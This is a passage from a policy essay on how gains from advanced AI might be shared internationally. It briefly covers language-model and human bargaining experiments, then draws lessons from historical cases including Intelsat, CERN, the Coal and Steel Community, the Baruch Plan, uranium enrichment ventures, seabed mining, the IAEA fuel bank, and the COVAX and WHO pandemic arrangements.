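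They also used 41 short tests to check whether the models understood the rules, the current position and the expected payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking who was ahead or working out what a choice was worth. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or only changing the labels for the two options, could alter their later choices in the race. When a model's choice changes with the labels, it is weak evidence of how the model weighs speed against safety.

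Even models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond quite differently to the risk, to the rival's last move or to being behind. Adding competitors did not consistently make the models more or less careful. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, instructions and settings they tested. The results are therefore a poor guide to what people would do, and a worse one to what governments would do. They are more useful as a warning to anyone who wants to replace human participants with language models to save money.

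### From students to governments

In the experiments with equal players, many people kept deals that a purely self-interested player would break. Most losers honoured a coin toss they could have ignored, and some people who had taken money kept the peace. There is little evidence that people would do the same when one side is far stronger. A computer enforced the toss for the students who faced a much stronger opponent, and only equally strong students could ignore it. Quek's results suggest that people become much less willing to trust an unenforced deal when power is about to shift.

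The small stakes in these experiments probably made people more willing to honour a lost coin toss than they would be with more to lose. A student who did so gave up about 25 cents. Students earned between $22 and $25 on average in the three conflict experiments, including a $20 fee for taking part. A government that honoured a lost draw for control of superintelligence would give up far more, and might believe that its survival was at risk.

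Small stakes may also make people look more aggressive. Turning down 23 points to enjoy a fight costs a player about 75 cents and puts no one's life at risk. Leaders who face a war that could destroy their country may be much more willing to take the money. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, a high cost of fighting kept the peace, which is some evidence for this.

Experimenters can fairly reply that the formal models depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size, so a game played for dollars can test them. This argument supports comparisons between versions of a game better than it supports the rates observed in any one version. Binding payments prevented nearly five times as many fights as non-binding ones, so it is reasonable to expect enforcement to help states too, but it would be rash to expect 58 per cent of governments to honour a lost coin toss.

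Other differences would remain even with enormous prizes. The students decided alone, while a head of government must persuade generals, legislators and voters, any of whom may refuse to accept the result. The students also bore the losses from their own fights, which leaders often pass on to others. But states have treaties, allies and records of past dealings, and a leader who cheats may suffer for it in dealings with countries that had no part in the original bargain. Laboratory experiments can add some of these features one at a time, but they cannot show how people behave when winning once would mean never having to bargain again.

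## Jointly owned projects in history: Intelsat, CERN, coal and steel, and nuclear enrichment

Governments have jointly owned important technologies for decades at a time, with far more to lose than volunteers in a laboratory. In some cases the owners' relative strength changed a great deal or their relations broke down, and the records show what the weaker owners kept. The most detailed record is that of Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, whose strongest member began with a majority of the votes and agreed to give it up.

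### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite system for telephone calls and television without partners, and foreign governments did not press it to share. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), American officials wanted a quick success after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviets did. They expected the telephone company AT&T to serve only rich countries if left alone. A worldwide system also needed ground stations on foreign soil and radio frequencies, which were allotted by an international body where each country had one vote.

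Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to raise money and find foreign partners. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of western European states agreed on interim terms for Intelsat. Each member's share of the satellites and of the votes matched its share of the funding. The founders based these shares on estimates of telephone traffic, which favoured the Americans.

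The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17 per cent between them, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 83 per cent of 61, or about 50.6 per cent. (Forethought gives the two American figures as 60.1 and 50.5 per cent.)

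The United States could win any ordinary vote in Intelsat alone. But fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and the charges to users, also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed at least one European vote. On some of these decisions, including the type of satellite, 8.5 per cent was enough after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay the choice of satellite but not prevent it.

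Intelsat's users paid charges, and the part that covered the cost of capital went back to the owners in proportion to their quotas. Members could also use inventions from the jointly financed contracts royalty-free, except those related to rockets. The managers were supposed to spread contracts among the members roughly by quota, but only when bids were equally good. In practice, American firms won most of the work. In 1972 the United States supplied 52 per cent of the capital, but Intelsat spent 92 per cent of its money there.

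In return for these terms, the Americans promised to renegotiate. The interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and a conference soon afterwards. Any new terms had to protect what members had already invested and let all of them contribute to general policy. Forethought says that both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, and that the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

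### The cap on American votes

The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The new negotiations began that year, and the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) came into force in 1973.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, and never below about 50.6% | In proportion to use, and never above 40% |
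| Major decisions | The United States plus members with 12.5% (sometimes 8.5%) | Four Governors with two thirds of the votes, or all the Governors but three |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

A board of Governors ran Intelsat, and most of them represented one large member or a group of smaller ones. If a Governor's share of the votes exceeded 40 per cent, the other Governors divided the excess equally, so the smallest gained as many votes as Britain did. With 40 per cent, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority. But a proposal could also pass, whatever the vote shares, if no more than three Governors withheld their support, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking it.

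From then on, each country's ownership share also followed its use of the system. Other countries' traffic grew faster than America's, and by 1999 the American share was about 22 per cent (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown?*), so the United States could no longer block a two-thirds vote by itself.

### What the United States kept outside the treaty

The United States had not shared its rockets, and other Intelsat members needed them to launch their own satellites. In a memorandum now in the US National Archives, an American official warned that if Europeans came to believe a planned Canadian domestic satellite would be wholly independent of Intelsat, the United States would have no way to refuse them launches for a regional system.

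France and West Germany were by then building a communications satellite, Symphonie. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* lists several motives, mainly to improve Europe's long-run position against the United States in aerospace. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, the rocket maker's own history, says the Americans would launch Symphonie only if its owners accepted a harsh clause against competition. In July 1973, a few months after the permanent agreement took effect, ministers from ten European countries approved a rocket of their own.

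The United States later used its position outside Intelsat to end the organization's near-monopoly. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest. All 108 other members backed a resolution urging governments not to take part in such systems linking the United States and Europe, but the American regulator licensed one anyway. The treaty allowed the members to find that a rival system would do Intelsat "significant economic harm", but gave them no way to enforce the finding, and they did not try. By 1999 Intelsat owned only 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in high orbit, and undersea fibre-optic cables had taken much of the telephone traffic.

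In 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which threatened to shut Intelsat out of most of its American business unless it became an ordinary company by fixed dates. The United States had one vote among more than 140 in Intelsat's assembly, but it could dictate the terms because Intelsat needed the American market. Katkin also records that Intelsat's members had already resolved in 1999 to privatise, and that its managers wanted to. The managers complained that decisions were slow and visible to competitors, and that the owners avoided risks because they faced unlimited liability. Intelsat handed its satellites to a private company in July 2001. Private investors bought that company in January 2005 for $5 billion, including $2 billion of debt.

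The weaker members kept part of what they had put in but lost their votes over the satellites. Their telephone administrations received shares in the new company, and those that still held them in 2005 were paid when the investors bought it. Countries that depended on Intelsat for their links abroad kept a legal right to service at no more than the old prices, and a small treaty body, ITSO, remained to supervise that service. ITSO has 149 member states and now oversees SES, the satellite company that bought Intelsat in July 2025 (ITSO 2026).

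ITSO has no satellites, so it can only enforce contracts. Katkin noted that privatisation made the system subject to American law, including any future trade sanctions. He thought Congress was unlikely to cut a country off, partly because of American commitments to the World Trade Organization. In 2002 and 2003 American defence officials objected to using Intelsat's satellites because Iraq and Iran held shares.

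### Why the strongest member let go

Forethought's explanation is that the United States cared most about a few early decisions, mainly the choice to place the satellites so high that each stays above the same point on the Earth. Such satellites need only simple ground stations, which suited both poor countries and the American armed forces. Once the members had made that choice, control was worth less to the United States.

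The direction of the power shift also mattered. Bargaining theory predicts trouble when the party that owes a share is about to become much stronger. In Intelsat, the United States owed the share, but its lead was shrinking, so it had less to gain each year by refusing to renegotiate. A country that leads in AI, by contrast, may expect its lead to grow. Forethought accepts that such a country would be less willing to trade later influence for early control, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

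Intelsat also differs from advanced AI in its military value. The United States armed forces had their own classified satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military programmes, so sharing the commercial system did little to weaken the United States militarily. The civilian and military uses of AI are much harder to separate. Forethought suggests admitting only close allies, or giving the founders full access and later members less. An "Intelsat for AGI" like this might be feasible, but it would presumably not include China.

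Intelsat was an agreement among friendly countries. Within a month of the 1962 law, the American government decided to negotiate outside the United Nations, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would cause delays. The Soviet Union set up its own small system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The western Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. In AI, allies would have more leverage. Forethought points out that the United States depends on chips made by TSMC in Taiwan and on machines made by ASML in the Netherlands, although this could change once it owned enough chips or could make them at home.

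### CERN: sharing results that nobody can take back

The members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, share scientific results, which are easier to divide than satellites because everyone can use all of them. Twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany now pays about a fifth of the budget. Each member has one vote in the governing council, and none receives a dividend. The convention bars CERN from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

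Russia was never a member of CERN, but it had observer status, and its institutes helped build the detectors of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the council suspended its observer status, and it let the cooperation agreement lapse on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access unless they found a post elsewhere. The council kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre at Dubna, near Moscow.

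The detector parts that Russia supplied stayed at CERN. Russian physicists can still read every published result, so publication is the only form of sharing there that a political break could not end.

People who call for a "CERN for AI" would have to decide how much of CERN's openness to copy. If a joint laboratory published its model weights, no member could lose access to them in a dispute, but the laboratory could not recall a dangerous system either. CERN's members could be open because discoveries about subatomic particles have had little direct use in commerce or war.

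### Coal and steel: binding a country before it recovers

After the Second World War, France faced the prospect of power shifting back to Germany, which had invaded it three times in seventy years. German industry would recover once the Allies lifted their controls. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, so that war between the two countries would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Paris in April 1951, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952.

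The Community did not own the mines or the steelworks, which stayed with their private or state owners. The members pooled decision rights over them:

- **The High Authority**, with nine officials sworn to take no instructions from governments, could ban price discrimination, block mergers and fine companies. No country could have more than two of the nine.
- **The governments** met in a council, where the High Authority needed a majority for some of its most important measures. The majority had to include a state that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value, which at first meant France or West Germany.
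- **The money** came from a small levy on production, which paid for loans, research and help for workers who lost their jobs.

The European Coal and Steel Community gave both France and West Germany something at once. French steelmakers could buy coal from the Ruhr on the same terms as German ones. West Germany got rid of the Allied authority that had controlled the Ruhr's output, and joined as an equal of France, which still occupied part of its territory. The historian Alan Milward thought the French motive was largely economic, since French industry needed German coal to modernise. Whatever its motive, France acted while it still had something to offer, because the controls could not end without its consent.

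By 1960 West Germany was producing about twice as much steel as France, as the French had feared. But France's seats, its access to coal and its place in the council did not shrink as German output grew. National governments could still refuse the Community's instructions. When unsold coal piled up in 1958 and 1959, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the larger members rejected the request. The treaty expired in 2002 after its full fifty years, and the European Union took over the Community's remaining money and set it aside for research on coal and steel.

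It is hard to say how much the Community contributed to the peace. American, British and French troops were in West Germany throughout, the Soviet threat gave the six members a common enemy, and coal lost much of its importance to oil. The same six governments also failed to form a common army, which would have had more direct military value than shared coal and steel. In 1952 they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, whose army would have included German soldiers, but the French parliament rejected it in August 1954. West Germany joined NATO the next year with an army of its own.

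### The Baruch Plan: who gives up what first

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it could not expect its monopoly to last. Some American scientists thought the Soviet Union would have a bomb within about five years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought it might take twenty. A government committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a group under David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority should own every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that could make bomb material. Individual countries could pursue only harmless uses.

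The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also proposed spreading the authority's plants among the leading countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have similar ones and time to respond. This would have protected the weaker parties without relying on the good intentions of the strongest.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, and said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss control.

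Each side's plan required the other to make an irreversible concession first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors, hand over its uranium and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after the last bomb was gone, American engineers would have known how to make another, and the United States and its friends would probably have had a majority in the authority. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their only clear military advantage without being able to check whether anyone else was building a bomb, at a time when the Soviet army was by far the largest force in Europe.

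Ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for the American proposals in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the proposals were never carried out. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb the previous year, so he may have intended to refuse the proposals regardless of the order of their steps. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Smaller steps might have helped with the uranium, but not with the knowledge of how to build a bomb. An agreement between an AI leader and a close follower would face the same problem if the leader had to reveal how its best system worked before it could verify that the follower had stopped its secret research.

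### Urenco and Eurodif: the same technology under different rules

Most nuclear power stations need uranium with a higher proportion of the easily split isotope than natural uranium contains. Enrichment plants raise that proportion, and the same plants can enrich uranium further to make material for a bomb. In the 1970s, two groups of countries built such plants together but shared them in very different ways.

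Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and set up Urenco, which enriches uranium in centrifuges. Each country has a one-third interest, with Germany's held through electricity companies. A joint committee of the three governments, each with one vote, must agree unanimously on matters such as exports and transfers of the technology. Urenco has plants in all three countries, although the German one did not open until 1985.

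This arrangement has lasted for more than fifty years. Any of the three governments can stop a sale, and the Dutch held up a contract to supply Brazil in the late 1970s until they were more satisfied with the safeguards against weapons use. The British government announced in 2013 that it would sell its third, but did not. No partner has tried to take over the others' plants, but they have had little reason to, since all three have been allies since before the company began.

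Sharing the technology among three countries gave outsiders more chances to steal it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, and they became the basis of its bomb programme.

Eurodif put its plant in France. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes Eurodif as a joint venture of Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain, whose partners paid for the plant and bought its output but did not help run it. France kept the technology, and only French law governed the operation. This was good for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it left the other partners without the information they needed to judge, for example, whether to invest in better equipment.

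Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a company that owned a quarter of Eurodif. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif and France 60 per cent, so Iran indirectly owned 10 per cent of the plant. In 1974 the Shah's government also lent $1 billion to help build the plant, which gave Iran the right to buy a tenth of the output. In 1977 it paid a further $180 million for future deliveries.

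Eurodif's plant began operating in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran, the weaker party, then broke the agreement. Ayatollah Khomeini's government had no interest in nuclear power at first, and it cancelled the contract and stopped paying. Iran asked for its loan back, while French firms demanded compensation for the cancelled orders. The firms also tried to seize the loan repayments that France owed, which led to a dispute over sovereign immunity in *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (1982). MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987) reports that France repaid $330 million as part of a deal to send the rest to arbitration, and that the Iranian parliament ratified the deal in May 1987. The two governments settled at the end of 1991, with Iran receiving a total of $1.6 billion. Prices in the United States had more than doubled since 1974, so Iran got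 back less in real terms than it had lent.

By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted its uranium. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its shares, but under the 1991 settlement they brought neither technology nor any right to uranium, as the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed. The shares paid dividends until the UN Security Council froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation and France then blocked the payments. In 2009 the French company that ran the plant said Iran had never received any enriched uranium from France, according to Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009).

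Iran recovered most of its money after twelve years of argument, because French firms also wanted a settlement and France wanted to protect its reputation as a borrower. It could not get the uranium, because the plant was in France and the French government thought a nuclear Iran would be more dangerous than France breaking its promise. Iranian officials have cited the affair ever since as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich its own uranium. The centrifuges it used to do so came from Khan's network, and so ultimately from Urenco's Dutch partner.

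### What six cases can establish

Intelsat shows that a dominant state can accept a minority of the votes in a joint project, and Urenco shows that governments can jointly control a technology that could produce weapons. Neither shows how often such things happen. Governments set up joint projects when the strongest party already likes the terms, and historians write about the famous ones. Projects that officials discussed but dropped before signing an agreement are mostly missing from the record, and including them would make joint ownership look less promising.

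The cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. The two plans that came closest to pooling weapons, the Baruch Plan and the European Defence Community, both failed, which fits the idea that military value prevents sharing. But the Baruch Plan was also the only one of the six arrangements that needed the two leading rivals to agree, so hostility may explain its failure just as well. And the members of all the ventures that lasted were mostly American allies, whom the United States discouraged from threatening one another.

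No member of these projects became overwhelmingly stronger than its partners after joining. West Germany outgrew France but never became strong enough to dictate to it. The United States was strongest in Intelsat at the start, and its position weakened every decade after that. These projects therefore provide no direct evidence on whether a division of gains would survive the kind of power shift people fear from AI.

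Urenco and Eurodif come closest to a controlled comparison, since both enriched uranium in Europe in the same decade. But they differed in two ways, because Urenco's partners had plants on their own soil and also remained on good terms. If Iran had been a Urenco partner with its own plant, its government would still have had the centrifuges after the revolution, whatever the other partners decided. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany would almost certainly have foreseen this, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing to it.

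## Promised shares and guaranteed supplies in history: seabed minerals, nuclear fuel and vaccines

Urenco's partners could refuse one another because each was due a plant on its own soil. Most countries would have nothing comparable in advanced AI, only a stronger party's promise of money, access or a place in a queue. Governments have already made such promises about seabed minerals, nuclear fuel and vaccines.

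### The seabed: everyone's property, and nobody's mine

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, mostly outside any country's waters. In the 1970s many governments expected companies to start collecting them soon, but only a few rich countries had companies that could. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea settled the question of ownership in 1982, before anyone had mined. Under *Principles Governing the Area*, the relevant section of the treaty, the international seabed is "the common heritage of mankind", and no state or company may appropriate any part of it. An International Seabed Authority acts for mankind as a whole and must arrange for the financial benefits to be shared equitably, with particular regard to developing countries.

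The drafters knew that a principle alone would not produce any payments, so they added rules for carrying it out. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private applicants had to offer two sites of equal value, and the Authority would keep one. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, and private miners could be required to sell the Enterprise their technology.

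The treaty also limited seabed nickel production, to protect countries with mines on land. The ceiling, set out in the United Nations' *The Area*, allowed seabed miners five years' worth of growth in world nickel demand, plus 60 per cent of any growth after mining began. If the world had been using a million tonnes a year and demand had grown by 3 per cent annually, the ceiling in the first year of mining would have been about 180,000 tonnes. The Enterprise had a reserved claim to 38,000 tonnes, about a fifth of that. No mine could produce more than 46,500 tonnes, so the remainder would have been enough for about three private mines of that size.

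The countries with the ships and money to mine the seabed rejected these terms. The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980 as an interim measure until it could accept a treaty, and President Reagan refused to sign the final one. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified it, nearly all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The treaty was about to come into force with hardly any member able to mine the seabed or pay for the Enterprise.

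That month the UN General Assembly rewrote the bargain in its *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which passed by 121 votes to none with seven abstentions.

| | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states pay for it | No state has to pay, and the Enterprise must begin with joint ventures |
| Mining technology | Private miners can be made to sell it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise buys it on the open market, and governments promise to help if it can't |
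| Nickel production | A ceiling, with 38,000 tonnes reserved for the Enterprise | No ceiling and no reserved tonnage |
| Aid to countries whose own mines suffer | Not tied to a particular source of money | Only from miners' payments and voluntary gifts |

The industrial states also got a way to block decisions. The Authority's council has 36 members divided into groups, and a majority of any one group can stop a substantive decision. The group that represents the largest investors has four members, so three of them can block a decision. The 1994 agreement reserved a seat in that group for the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. The Clinton administration signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved it, so the United States is not a member and other countries fill the group's seats.

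Developing countries voted for these changes because they would have been worse off without them. They had legal title to the minerals but no means of reaching them, so the states that did have the means could set the terms. The changes kept the statement of principle word for word but removed the money and technology behind it. They also brought most of the industrial world into the treaty, including Germany, Japan and Britain, which had stayed out until then.

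Nobody has mined the international seabed commercially, so no country has received a share of the proceeds. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts. More than 40 governments want a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental damage, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company wants to mine can demand that the Authority finish its mining rules within two years. Nauru did this in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023 without agreed rules. The Authority's 2026 session in Jamaica also ended without them, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

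The United States has decided not to wait. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining inside and outside American waters, partly to counter China's influence, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America’s Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025). The order relies on the stopgap law of 1980. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied under that law even though two of its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority. An American agency has certified the exploration application, and conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on both the exploration licence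 and a mining permit by mid-December, Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The two subsidiaries are suing the Authority. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the suit as the first contentious case to reach the tribunal's seabed chamber.

Strictly speaking, the United States is not breaking a treaty promise, because it never joined the treaty. The treaty forbids its members to recognise an outsider's title to the minerals, but this matters only if the outsider needs a member's ports, refineries or customers. So although the regime claims to act for all mankind, it has the least influence over the countries that can most easily do without it. An AI agreement that left out a leading developer would have the same weakness from the start.

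### Nuclear fuel: a treaty clause and a warehouse

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV promised them "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses, and Article VI committed all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament. Article V also offered a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. No country ever received such an explosion, and probably none still wants one.

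The word "possible" left the suppliers to decide how much they would share. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. India had never joined the treaty, but the main exporters responded by restricting sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants to buyers in general, including treaty members. They went on selling reactors and fuel, and today more than twenty states without nuclear weapons generate nuclear power. The exporters thus kept the part of the promise that left buyers dependent on them. Their reason was respectable, since the same plants can make material for bombs. An AI leader could give the same reason for selling access to a system while withholding the means of building one.

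A country that relies on a single foreign supplier can lose its supply when that supplier's legislature changes the law. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's power station at Tarapur for thirty years. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do. The two governments argued for four years before agreeing that France would supply the fuel instead, which allowed India to keep the station running.

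The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the treaty, owns the fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years. A state can buy from it only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it can't get fuel in any other way. The uranium arrived between October and December 2019. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and Kuwait, pledged $150 million, which covers the estimated costs until 2036.

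The bank differs from the promises around it because the donors have already paid. A donor that later quarrels with a country that needs fuel has nothing left to withhold, and the IAEA's staff do not have to persuade a government to give up something it wants for itself.

The bank can sell only to a country that has a full inspection agreement in force and no open question about its compliance before the IAEA's board. Iran, whose quarrel with France over Eurodif is the standard argument for having such a bank, would probably fail this test because its compliance has come before the board repeatedly since 2003. The bank is in Kazakhstan, which has no direct outlet to the ocean, so the IAEA needed a transit agreement with Russia, itself one of the largest sellers of enriched uranium, and later arranged a route through China as well. The stock would also run out quickly if several countries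 needed it at once.

The plant's operator has said that nobody has ever asked for the uranium, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This may mean the market works well enough, or that countries worried about being cut off don't trust the bank either. The bank has not persuaded Iran to give up enrichment.

### Influenza: contracts signed before the emergency

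At the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the laboratories of the World Health Organization (WHO). An Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia did not expect to be able to buy the vaccine. The refusal endangered everyone, and it gave poorer countries something to bargain with.

In the swine flu pandemic of 2009, rich countries reserved most of the vaccine that factories could make. The United States and several others promised a tenth of their supply to the WHO, but the US government then decided to vaccinate Americans at high risk first. Australia told its own manufacturer to fill the domestic order before the American one. The WHO eventually delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, beginning in January 2010, after the worst of the pandemic had passed in most places.

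In 2011, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine maker that wants virus samples from the WHO's network must sign a contract before a pandemic and accept at least two commitments from a list. It can promise to donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, to reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices, or to license its technology to makers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, half of its running costs. The WHO estimates that the contracts would supply more than 400 million doses in a pandemic.

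The contracts set a share of output instead of a number of doses. A buyer that orders 50 million doses can end up behind others in the queue, but a company that owes a tenth of its output has to ship a tenth of each week's production that week. The company also has no new decision to make once a pandemic begins.

No influenza pandemic has happened since, so the contracts are untested. They bind manufacturers, but governments were the ones that held vaccine back in 2009. They also depend on companies needing physical samples, and a company that can build a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may never have to sign one.

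### COVAX: late in the queue

No such framework existed for coronaviruses. In 2020 the WHO and two vaccine alliances, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to pool countries' money, buy vaccines in bulk and share them out by population. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Under the WHO's allocation plan, every participant would get enough for a fifth of its people before any got more.

The plan applied only to the doses that COVAX bought. Rich countries could join and still sign their own contracts, and they did, often for several times what their populations needed. They had cash in the spring of 2020, when manufacturers were taking advance orders, while COVAX was still raising money. By the time it had enough to place large orders, other buyers had already reserved much of the early output.

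COVAX then relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine. The first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. A month later infections rose steeply in India, the government stopped most vaccine exports, and the Serum Institute sent COVAX almost nothing more until November. The contract remained valid, but it bound only the company, which could not ship without its government's permission.

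In September 2021, when most adults in western Europe had been vaccinated, about 2 per cent of people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, so it had met less than half of its target on time. Supply then stopped being the problem. Rich countries donated their leftover doses, many of them close to expiry, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because the doses would expire too soon. COVAX closed at the end of 2023 after delivering almost 2 billion doses.

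COVAX delivered roughly the number of doses it had promised, but two years late. Its defenders reasonably argue that those doses probably prevented a very large number of deaths, and that the 92 poorer countries it subsidised would have received fewer doses without it. But most of a vaccine's benefit comes from having it before a wave arrives, and the donor countries used the early doses themselves.

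### The pandemic annex: arguing about when the duty begins

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, tries to extend the influenza model to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their output as they produce it. They would donate at least half of that, with the rest "reserved at affordable prices", as The Peninsula reported. Third World Network, a campaign group, notes that only the donated 10 per cent is firm, because the rest depends on each company's nature and capacity. "Affordable" is also undefined. Indonesia proposes a price equal to the verified cost of production plus a margin, but the maximum margin is still blank in a table by the South Centre (2025), a body that advises developing countries.

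Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. A fifth of that would have been 2.2 billion, more than COVAX's target. Even the guaranteed tenth, 1.1 billion, would have been slightly more than COVAX had delivered by mid-January 2022, and the doses would have begun to arrive in the first weeks of production. This assumes that every manufacturer took part, including the Chinese ones, and that no government blocked vaccine exports.

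None of this applies yet. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have settled an annex on how it will work, known as PABS, for pathogen access and benefit-sharing. On 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year and a mandate that includes legally binding contracts with the WHO, as Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports. Two models are on the table:

- **The African group's model** leaves pathogens and raw data under the control of the countries that supply them, and users accept binding obligations before they get access.
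- **The European Union's model** links existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users.

Both include binding contracts in some form, so the dispute is mainly about who must sign and when. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing ones, proposed standard contracts that would apply from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that such duties would slow early research, burden small companies and drive users to other sources. When talks resumed in September 2026, several blocs of developing countries asked for standard contracts. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU objected to what its negotiator called a "transactional approach". Indonesia answered that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to.

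Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that both sides are applying pressure at a weak point, because companies can get a pathogen from several places and it is hard to prove which sample or sequence a product came from. In Love's view, governments have much firmer leverage when a company asks for approval to sell. Covid-19 supports the claim that pathogens are hard to control. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome online on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later. But a company would mind losing the American or European market far more than losing a poor country's, so using approval as leverage would need rich governments to act on behalf of others.

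The September round ended without consensus, and countries had not decided whether the annex should exclude influenza, which has its own framework (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After the November round, they repeated that they would finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026.

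### Why some promises were easier to keep

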